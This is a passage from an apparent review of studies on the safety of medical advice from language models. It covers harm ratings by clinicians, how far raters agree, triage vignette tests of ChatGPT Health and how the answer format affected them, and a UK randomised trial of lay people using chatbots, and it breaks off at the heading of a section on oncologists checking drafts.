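The 56% is a share of questions, and each model answered each question five times. A question counted as harmful if either dentist objected to any of the five answers. If every answer independently had a 15% chance of an objection, the chance of at least one objection in five would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. The real rate per answer was probably higher than 15%, because some questions repeatedly get bad answers, but it was probably well below 56%. A third of the questions also contained false information or asked about harmful treatments, to stress the models.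 The figure is a reasonable estimate of how often at least one of five people asking the same awkward question would get an answer that worried a dentist, but it doesn't mean that most dental advice from these models was dangerous.

Mysior and colleagues then added a standing instruction to answer safely, and the figure fell to 30%. They treat the improvement as an upper bound because they wrote the instruction after seeing the questions and the first answers. Some of the new answers were so brief and guarded that the dentists marked them as not useful, since the patient might look elsewhere. The instruction had replaced some harmful answers with vague ones, and a rating form that covered only harm would have recorded this as an improvement without showing the loss of usefulness.

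Llama's rate also depended on the language of the question. Without the safety instruction, it was 50% in English and 93% in Polish. The other three models in that comparison showed no significant difference between languages.

### When experts answer the same questions

A harm rate of 12% or 16% is hard to interpret without knowing how doctors would do under the same rules. *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues, 2025) compares doctors with a model in radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation. Doctors at European hospitals wrote down questions that came up in their daily work, and the researchers picked 50 at random. Three specialists with at least ten years' experience answered all of them, as did OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model that ran on a single desktop computer. The doctor who had asked each question then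 rated the four answers without being told who had written them.

These doctors considered eight of the model's 50 answers (16%) potentially harmful, and 19 of the specialists' 150 (13%). Average quality was also similar, at 3.38 out of 5 for the model and 3.63 for the specialists. The three specialists gave four, seven and eight potentially harmful answers, so the model had as many as the worst of them and twice as many as the best.

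The difference between 16% and 13% is not statistically significant, but the study was too small to show that the model and the specialists are equally safe. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 8 points in the model's favour to 15 points against it. Although the names were hidden, the raters correctly identified 72% of the model's answers and 78% of the specialists', probably in part because the model wrote about twice as many words. A doctor's distrust or admiration of AI could therefore have affected the scores.

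The specialists' 13% may partly reflect how short their answers were. They were instructed to reply as they would to a colleague, in as much detail as they liked, but their typical answer was about 17 words long, which left little room for conditions and exceptions. The comparison shows that short written advice is risky whoever writes it, but it may underrate the specialists, because in a real conversation the colleague would ask a follow-up question.

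### Scoring against one patient's record

The radiation oncology questions contained no patient details, for privacy reasons, so it is difficult to tell whether an answer goes beyond the facts of a case. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built their test from the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose. They divided each patient's care into six phases, from the first investigations to follow-up after treatment. At each decision point, they gave the model only what the doctors could have known at that time. A list of specific requirements, about 19 per case and 17,688 in all, set out what the answer needed to contain and what it must not claim.

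A language model scored the answers because no team of doctors could check so many requirements for 30 models. Three clinicians rechecked 108 answers. They agreed with the scoring model on 80.1% of individual judgements and with each other on 84.0%.

Omissions outnumbered errors in 29 of the 30 models, but the balance varied sharply by phase. When planning the first investigations, the models left out 33.4% of the required decisions and got 0.3% wrong. They typically proposed the biopsy and the scans but did not propose testing for hepatitis B or checking the patient's hearing and teeth before treatment. When stating how far the cancer had spread, they left out 3.1% of decisions but got 48.2% wrong, for example by treating an ambiguous lymph node as cancerous. A reviewer who looks only for false statements would therefore find almost nothing to correct in the plans for first investigations,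 even though about a third of the required decisions were missing.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how they phrased the request, keeping the record and the requirements the same. With a broad, open request, the quality of decisions fell in all 30 models, by a median of about 10 points out of 100. Answers tended to be incomplete, and one no longer mentioned confirming the cancer with a biopsy. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because a sensible answer to a broader question may not cover everything on a list written for a narrower one. A detailed checklist raised decision quality slightly in 28 models, but in 28 models it also led to more claims that the record didn't support. It also pushed the models into overly specific advice. One answer stated that the patient had an inflamed gullet, which nobody had confirmed, and recommended interrupting radiotherapy without establishing whether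 the patient was still receiving it.

### How far raters agree

Harm ratings are professional opinions, so they differ between clinicians. Researchers often measure agreement with the kappa statistic, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa values vary widely in these studies.

| Study | What the raters decided | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
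| Yu and colleagues | Is the answer potentially unsafe? | 0.85 |
| Mysior and colleagues | Is the answer harmful? | 0.72 |
| Mysior and colleagues | Does it contain an error or invention? | 0.39 |
| Low and colleagues | Is it good enough to justify or change practice? | 0.38 |
| Low and colleagues | Which of the five answers is best? | 0.31 |

The dentists agreed more about harm than about whether an answer contained a factual error, which one might not expect. Perhaps any dentist can recognise advice that would damage a tooth, but deciding whether an imprecise sentence is false takes judgement. The specialists in the kidney study agreed most, probably because they had trained together and shared a written standard. Their agreement doesn't show that the standard was right, and doctors without the training might well have rated the same answers differently.

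Clinicians seem to agree least on whether the evidence supports a conclusion, which is the most important question for identifying overly specific advice. In the cancer study, one group of requirements concerned the patient's current condition and whether the record held enough evidence to determine it. Pairs of clinicians agreed on only 69% of those judgements. If experts often disagree on this question, no scoring form can precisely measure how often answers are overly specific.

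High scores can make agreement between raters hard to measure. In *Offline-First Quantized AI*, Okenla, John and colleagues (2026) tested a maternal-health assistant that runs on a phone without an internet connection. Clinicians rated 150 of its answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including safety. The average was 3.80, and 147 answers met the standard for acceptance. Completeness got the lowest marks. Yet the intraclass correlations used to measure agreement were near zero. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. When almost every answer gets a 4, the scores hardly vary, and one rater's occasional 3 accounts for much of the variation. Okenla and colleagues point out that a rater who is consistently stricter than the others also lowers the value.

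Agreement can therefore be near zero even when raters mostly gave the same score, but it means the scores are almost useless for telling the safer answers from the less safe ones. The assistant may be very good, or the questions may have been too easy to expose its faults. The most informative safety result is probably that one answer in 150 was flagged for a critical error. Any single clinician could flag an answer this way, whatever its average score.

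Other studies can't report agreement between raters. In the Google evaluation, one clinician rated each answer, and in the heart study, one clinician rated everything. A single strict or lenient rater can shift such a result by several points without anyone being able to tell.

### Tidy questions and single replies

Most of these questions are cleaner than the ones patients type. Yu and colleagues started from forums and search trends, then had experts translate, merge and polish the wording. Mysior and colleagues wrote their own versions of common forum topics. In the maternal-health study, the developers' doctors wrote the questions and revised 40 of the 150 to spell out details such as the stage of pregnancy, the severity of a symptom or the medicines taken. Adding such details makes sense if each question needs a clear correct answer, but it removes the gaps that lead a model to guess.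 The test will therefore tend to underestimate how often the assistant gives overly specific advice to real women.

The clinicians also nearly always judged a single reply. In the kidney study, the researchers kept only the first answer and never responded to it. A chatbot that asked how much urine the patient was passing might therefore have lost marks for being incomplete, while one that guessed could have been right by luck. Rating a single reply can also miss bad advice that follows a good first answer. Okenla and colleagues tested 45 longer conversations, but a language model judged them, mainly on whether the assistant remembered earlier details.

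New models also come out faster than journals publish studies of them. The dental answers date from March to June 2025 but were published in July 2026, when GPT-4o was several generations old. The kidney study was published less than four months after its last question, which is unusually quick. Newer models generally have more medical knowledge, so the older harm rates are poor estimates of today's. The kinds of fault have changed less, and in mid-2026 specialists were still objecting to missing conditions and unjustified numbers in answers that contained few plainly absurd statements.

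Only the Google and radiation oncology studies included clinicians' answers for comparison. In the other studies, readers can't tell how much of the reported harm is due to the machine rather than to strict raters or difficult questions.

In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 247 evaluations from a January 2025 search. Accuracy was by far the most common subject, measured in 143 of them (58%). Only 23 (9%) had results on harmful information, two on privacy and none on security. The reviewers conclude that the evidence is too narrow to support claims that language models are ready for high-stakes clinical use. They stress that the gap lies in what researchers have measured and does not prove that the models perform badly.

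That conclusion is fair, but the detailed counts are less dependable. A language model sorted the results into categories, and the team checked the sorting with an automated consistency test, without independent human raters. The categories came from Japanese business guidelines, which put relevance under "prevention of misinformation" and completeness under "data quality". The review therefore can't show how many studies looked for off-topic or vague answers. It does show that 57 studies covered internal medicine and 40 covered surgery, while three covered general practice, where many people first take a new symptom.

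## Tests of urgency advice on written cases

When somebody describes a new symptom to a chatbot, the most important part of the answer may be how soon to see a doctor. Clinicians call this decision triage. Under-triage means advising too little urgency, and over-triage means advising too much. Researchers test triage advice with vignettes, which are descriptions of patient cases written for the purpose.

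In the best-known test of this kind, ChatGPT Health, the health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, under-triaged 52% of emergencies. A later replication with other models showed that such rates depend heavily on the answer format a model has to use.

### The ChatGPT Health study

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began testing two days after ChatGPT Health's launch. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as laboratory results and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race (Black or White), the patient's gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient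 faced an obstacle to getting care.

Each response had to contain a short explanation, a confidence rating and one of four letters:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: book an appointment some time in the coming weeks
- C: get medical attention within 24–48 hours
- D: leave for the emergency room immediately

Under the instructions, the chatbot had to use only the information in the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians used published guidelines to set the correct urgency levels, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.90). They accepted two neighbouring levels for half of the vignettes and one level for the rest. The table shows results for the vignettes with a single correct level.

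| Correct level | Vignettes | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 8 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B (weeks) | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C (24–48 hours) | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D (emergency) | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Over-triage of people who could have stayed at home fell from 95% without the measurements to 34% with them, so much of it was caution in the absence of reassuring results. Some of it may also reflect a strict answer key. For example, the key's answer for a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding was to stay at home. The chatbot advised more urgency in 31 of 32 responses, and many doctors would also want to see that patient.

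In the vignettes with two acceptable levels of urgency, the chatbot departed from its baseline answer in 13.3% of responses when the message included a relative's reassuring remark, and in 3.3% when it did not. Of the 40 changed answers (32 with the remark and eight without), only 21 were less urgent than the baseline. Only three of all 480 responses to these vignettes fell below the lowest acceptable level. Where only one level was correct, the remark, race and gender had no significant effect on under-triage, although the study was too small to rule out an important difference by race.

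In the most worrying responses, the explanation included a danger that the advice did not reflect. In one vignette, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and had low oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide. People having an asthma attack usually breathe out extra carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that they are tiring. ChatGPT Health described it as an early sign of poor ventilation, noted that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences", and chose C. It also chose C in another vignette after identifying early diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider even mild ketoacidosis an emergency.

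They also tested 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and a banner linking to a US crisis line appeared for only four of them. For one patient who had thought of a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no laboratory results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. Normal laboratory results are not evidence against a risk of suicide. The answer format was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference.

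### The four vignettes behind the emergency figure

The 51.6% represents 33 errors in 64 responses. All 64 responses came from four vignettes, two on asthma and two on ketoacidosis, with and without measurements for each condition. Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors, and the other five came from the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results. When the same patient gave only symptoms, the chatbot chose the emergency room all 16 times.

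After one of the journal's reviewers raised the small number of emergencies before publication, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, though neither mix of cases represents what users ask about. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the chatbot recognises textbook emergencies but misses those that depend on how an illness is developing. The results fit this conclusion, but it is still a hypothesis because the test included only two developing illnesses.

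The same reviewer asked them to let the chatbot answer freely. They kept single-letter answers because these made scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that the format could hide more hedged advice. They also argued that their error rate was probably a lower bound, since real users give less complete information than a clinician's vignette does. Their emergency results offer little support for this, since under-triage was 56% with measurements and 47% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

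### What changed when the models could answer freely

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of how much the test itself contributed to the measured triage failures. The researchers used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region.

For the first study, language models wrote 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models answered the scenarios in the exam format and also when they were presented as ordinary patient messages, with no restrictions on the reply. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with the ordinary messages. The researchers then changed only the form of the answer for one asthma case and ran each version 25 times per model.

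| Model | Correct with a forced letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models therefore recommended emergency care in their own words but usually picked the letter for a less urgent option. Requiring a letter doesn't always have this effect. On the original study's asthma case without measurements, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 conditions, while Claude Opus did so in seven.

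The second study used the original 60 vignettes, but only in the condition with a White man, no reassuring remark and no obstacle to care. Six models answered the original prompt, the same wording without the answer instructions, and a version rewritten in a patient's voice. They answered the rewritten version both in free text and with a single letter. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency. Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters.

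| Wording and form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's voice, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free text did slightly worse overall and much worse on the emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their earlier suggestion that natural conversation corrects the models' triage errors, and changed "not model capability" in their title to "not only model capability".

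The answers behind the 50% weaken it as confirmation of the original finding. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage on these four vignettes received a C. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The judge models had instructions to score the main recommendation and disregard contingencies, so they often scored this advice as C. When asked to answer the same message with a letter, the models chose D all 12 times.

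The experiment shows that changing the answer format can more than double the measured rate of missed emergencies, even when the wording of the case stays the same. It can't show how much of the change comes from the scoring and how much from the advice, because the models wrote a new answer for each format. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT Health's advice was safe. According to the original study's log, that product ran on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than most of those in the replication. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four emergencies in the one condition that the replication used, so 25% is a fairer comparison than 52%.

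Leaving out the other 15 conditions may also have made the models look safer. In the first study, when the original ketoacidosis case was presented without laboratory results, Claude Opus sent the patient to the emergency room in all eight conditions without a relative's reassuring remark, but in only one of the eight with it. The remark may therefore matter more in a clear emergency than the ChatGPT Health results suggest, at least for some models.

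The models did badly on the asthma case without measurements in every format. Only four of 12 answers to the original prompt chose the emergency room, and none of the free-text answers in the patient's voice did. The models may be making the same mistake, or D may be the wrong label. Three physicians had chosen D based on asthma guidelines, but the physician who audited the replication's answers did not think it was the only defensible choice for someone who could still speak in full sentences. Most of the 52% depends on whether D is the right label, which remains unresolved.

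### Is conditional advice vague?

Of the 720 free-text answers in a patient's voice, 60% made more urgent care depend on something the models didn't know, such as a glucose reading or whether the symptoms came back. On the four emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 answers (71%) did. Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted these answers by searching for key phrases, so the figures are approximate. They also found that 37% of all the free-text answers asked the patient a direct question.

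Conditional answers can be good practice. Doctors routinely tell patients which changes in their condition mean they should come back, a practice called safety-netting. *Large language models for late-life depression* treats complete safety-netting as a mark of a safe answer, and found it in 44 of 60 answers from ChatGPT and 30 of 60 from Doubao. A model that doesn't know a patient's ketone level would be guessing if it called the level dangerous. On this view, a conditional answer starts a conversation, but the test ends before the patient can reply.

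The objection to them is that a sick person has to make the decision. Someone with ketoacidosis may be nauseated, have no ketone strips and become confused as the illness worsens. They may also stop reading at "be seen today" and book an afternoon appointment. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, argues that safety depends on the concrete next action, and that urgent-sounding language isn't enough. For asthma, the models often recommended "urgent care or the emergency department", which sounds urgent but leaves the patient to choose between two quite different places.

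The ketoacidosis vignettes favour the first view. When the message included laboratory results, all 12 free-text answers directed the patient to the emergency department, and the models gave conditional advice only when those results were missing. This is better than in Afrasyab's experiment, where models often answered confidently when half the message was missing. The answers to the asthma case with measurements are harder to defend. The patient had supplied the important readings, yet four or five of the 12 free-text answers, depending on the judge, did not direct the patient to the emergency department.

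Whether a conditional answer is vague therefore depends on the condition. "Check your ketones now, and go to the emergency department if they are high or you can't check" gives the patient a specific task and covers the case where they can't do it. "Seek help if things get worse" is also conditional, but leaves the patient to decide what counts as worse. A search for key phrases can't reliably distinguish the two, so the 60% doesn't measure the rate of either vagueness or good practice. Testing what a worried person would do after reading either sentence also requires a trial with real users rather than a vignette.

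In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 cases on three small open models. They gave conditional answers, which the four-letter scale could not represent, a separate label, "deferred". Deferred answers were rare, with four from Gemma 3 12B, two from Qwen3-8B and none from Gemma 3 4B. One answer set different blood-pressure thresholds for going to the emergency room, a same-day clinic or a visit within two weeks. A clinician judged three of Gemma 3 12B's four deferred answers appropriate.

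The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could tell emergencies from other cases using the models' internal activity. It could do so almost perfectly while the models processed the case description, whichever form of answer came next. Just before the answer began, the signal was weaker in the Gemma models, and in Qwen the classifier did no better than chance. This might help explain how a chatbot can describe a danger and then recommend waiting, but the researchers didn't establish that the weaker signal caused the errors, and they didn't examine ChatGPT Health. They also warn that free-text answers still miss emergencies.

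### OpenAI's reply and later tests

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the original study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also told Medical Economics that it built the tool for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. This is a fair objection to the single letter, but it doesn't show that a conversation would have produced safer advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing this with scripted patient replies, so that a model can ask questions and still get the same case every time. They call this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work.

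Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the critique. The senior author, Girish Nadkarni, told Healthcare Brew that people will use the tool for medical decisions whatever its stated purpose. In an interview with OPB for *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), he said the problem was in cases with an "element of time", where the chatbot sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated how long a patient could wait.

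The product has since changed. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. Nobody seems to have repeated the triage test on ChatGPT Health since then, but Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says the original team plans to evaluate updated versions.

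In tests, other recent models still miss emergencies, at rates that vary with the model and the subject. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in four of 50 high-risk responses about breathing problems from ChatGPT-5.5, eight from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level 89% of the time. They generally recognised emergencies but more often confused routine appointments with care at home. Half of the vignettes were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

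The models' stated confidence is little help in finding their errors. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the gap disappeared once Ramaswamy and colleagues accounted for differences between vignettes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence each time.

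## A randomised trial with members of the public

A written test case gives the model every relevant fact, and the test ends when the model answers. In ordinary use, a person has to choose which facts to type and then decide what to do about the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested both steps in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. When given the full cases directly, three language models named a relevant medical condition 94.9% of the time. People who worked through the same cases with those models' help did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than a control group using ordinary sources.

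### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, from a cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed on the surface of the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The scenarios also included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

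Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or a control group, who could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

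Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. They chose a course of action and named every condition they thought relevant. A response counted as correct if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list, even if others were not.

### Where the right answer got lost

The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage. The control group's figure comes from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

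| Group | Model alone, given the whole case | Model, in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |
| Control | – | – | 47% |

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition about 29 percentage points less often in conversations with participants than when it was given the full case, mostly because it no longer had the full case. Participants listed a relevant condition in their answers less often still, by at least another 31 points. In nearly half of the conversations where GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition, and possibly more, the participant did not list one.

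Participants struggled partly because the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Doctors also consider several possible diagnoses, but they know which findings would rule each one out, and a list of conditions without that information is vague.

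The choice of action matters more for safety than the diagnosis, since a person who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind will still see a doctor. The chatbots made no detectable difference to this choice. About 43% of all responses were correct, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so even someone who copied their advice would often have chosen the wrong action. That figure comes from multiple-choice answers, a format that can change a model's triage advice.

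On their website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement than chatbots. The trial supports this for naming a condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, but not for deciding where to seek care. People who had used GPT-4o were still more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

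### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pain that had lasted an hour, but did not say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, although nothing in the message favoured that over gallstones. Missing facts tend to produce overly specific answers of this kind.

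The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. That seems harsh, because people without medical training can't be expected to know that the location of a pain distinguishes one diagnosis from another, and a doctor would have asked where it was. Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, made the same point to the newspaper.

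In two of the 30 conversations, the model gave off-topic answers because it expanded on a single unimportant term, "pre-eclampsia" (a complication of pregnancy) in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. These answers resemble the travel advice that an older model gave to the brother of a man with locked-in syndrome. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that it also happens when people describe a problem in their own words. In another conversation, the model gave a participant in Britain part of an American phone number and then recommended Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line.

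In one example, two participants given the same brain haemorrhage scenario both used GPT-4o. One described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and pain from light. The model suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room, fluids and an over-the-counter painkiller. The other described similar symptoms but said the headache had come on suddenly and was their worst ever, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this person to go to an emergency room.

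"Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told the newspaper. But "suddenly" is medically important here, since a severe headache that starts abruptly is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, and a doctor would also react more strongly to the second message. The model's mistake was in how it handled the first message. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so that message already justified urgent care, or at least a question about how the headache began. GPT-4o said that the cause "might" be a migraine, but its plan was safe only if that guess was right. Its closing advice to consult a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse was vague, because it gave no time limit and didn't explain what would count as worse.

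In two conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more information. Several participants narrowed the conversation by asking, for example, whether the problem could be related to stress, and one justified their decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others coped well, including one given the kidney stone scenario who noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

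### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often cite exam scores as evidence that a model is ready for medical use. Bean and colleagues therefore gave the three models 236 questions that mentioned the scenarios' conditions, taken from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually passed, but their scores were almost unrelated to how well people did using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Exam questions supply the relevant facts and list the possible answers, so they test a model's medical knowledge, which was not the main obstacle in this trial.

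Simulated patients seem closer to real use. GPT-4o, playing the patient, read the scenario, asked one of the three models for help in simple language, and then answered the same two questions as the human participants. Across 300 conversations, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time.

These simulated conversations reproduced part of the fall from 94.9%, but they didn't predict which scenarios people would find difficult. Simulated and human scores were unrelated for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing an action. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one, while human participants varied widely. This is probably because a language model acting as a patient presents the facts in an orderly way and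 interprets the reply correctly, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. These differences are another reason for caution about Abbasian and colleagues' experiment, which relied on simulated patients.

### Old models, invented illnesses and paid volunteers

All three models date from 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had retired the model used in the trial and that its current models are significantly better at health questions. One of the trial's researchers replied in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. But those studies mostly used written cases, so they can't show whether people now benefit more from using a chatbot.

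The models already named a relevant condition almost every time when they had the full case, so more medical knowledge would add little there. Any large improvement on that task would have to come from asking better questions and explaining the answer more clearly. Better medical knowledge could help more with the choice of action, which the models alone got wrong more than 40% of the time.

The participants were also not ill. Someone in real pain knows where it hurts without rereading a page of text, and has a stronger reason to keep asking questions than a participant paid £2.25. But a frightened person may write less clearly, and real patients are not given a summary that mentions the stiff neck. These differences could have raised or lowered the results. Carelessness among paid volunteers probably lowered the scores in every group, so the comparison between groups is more dependable than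 the percentages themselves.

The control group could search the web, so the trial compared chatbots with search engines and didn't test whether a chatbot is better than no help at all. British participants could also use the NHS website, a free and well-known source that many countries lack. Search engines made only limited use of AI summaries at the time, so a control group today would probably read some AI-written advice too.

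### Trials since then, and chatbots that ask first

No published trial seems to have repeated this design with a model from 2026. Later studies each test part of the problem, and the evidence is more encouraging about getting facts from the user to the model than about getting advice back to the user.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's experiment with people who had real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app in the United States each completed a conversation with one of five randomly assigned versions of a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, much as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four drew out more information. Two of these covered the standard points of a medical history, and two asked questions the model chose. Each version produced a list of possible diagnoses, which counted as accurate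 if one of the top five matched the diagnosis the participant reported receiving from a health professional.

Each of the four interviewing versions was more accurate than the one that let the user lead, by about 28% on average. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard medical topics and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that interviewing improves the model's list. But only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and nobody checked those reports against medical records. More importantly, the experiment measured the accuracy of the list, not what people concluded from it. Participants in the British trial struggled to choose among about two suggestions, and choosing from five could be harder.

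Users also have to notice a chatbot's questions. In one round of interviews for *Towards Better Health Conversations*, only one of ten people directly answered the questions a model placed within or after its long replies. One participant thought they were rhetorical. The researchers later moved the questions into a separate column, and many more people answered them.

Ordinary chatbots have been slow to start asking follow-up questions. In that project's final experiment, 90% of first replies from the unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash contained no question. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a test on ten written cases in September 2025, found that ChatGPT asked only one follow-up question across all the cases and Gemini asked none. The NHS's online symptom checker flagged three of the cases as emergencies on its opening page and asked between eight and 22 questions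 about each of the others. OpenAI told the New York Times that ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as it used to, but that could still be rare if it hardly ever asked before.

A German trial isolated the other step, in which a person uses the advice to make a decision. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 lay people how urgently a patient needed care, showed them advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app that asks structured questions, and then asked again. The cases came from real patients' own descriptions. The researchers had already entered them, so participants saw only the finished advice and could not leave out facts when typing. Correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among those who saw Ada's advice, but did not really change among those who saw ChatGPT's (54.8% to 54.2%).

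That trial also used an old version of ChatGPT, since the data come from March 2024. The result doesn't prove that ChatGPT explained its advice badly, because the advice may have been little better than the participants' own judgement. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that language models chose the right urgency 57.8% to 76.0% of the time and lay people 47.3% to 62.4%, which leaves limited room for the models to improve lay people's decisions. In Kopka and colleagues' separate interviews with 24 people, though, some criticised generic answers and some found the amount of information overwhelming.

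Ada's result shows that software can improve lay people's decisions about urgency, but not which feature was responsible, because Ada differs from ChatGPT in how it collects symptoms and how it presents its advice. In a trial registered as NCT07250516 and listed on Syfrah, lay people use either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, and their decisions are compared with their first, unaided guesses. That design could separate the effect of a chatbot from what people already know, which the British trial could not do.

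## Experiments on clinicians who check drafts

Members of the public often can't tell which of a chatbot's suggestions to trust, and health systems that use draft replies depend on clinicians to judge better. The few experiments on this suggest that clinicians correct some unsafe drafts but send many others uncorrected. In the most direct test, at least 13 of 20 doctors failed to correct the error in each of four faulty drafts. However, a small study that compared answers written with and without drafts found more harmful answers among those that doctors wrote from scratch.

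### Six oncologists and 100 invented questions

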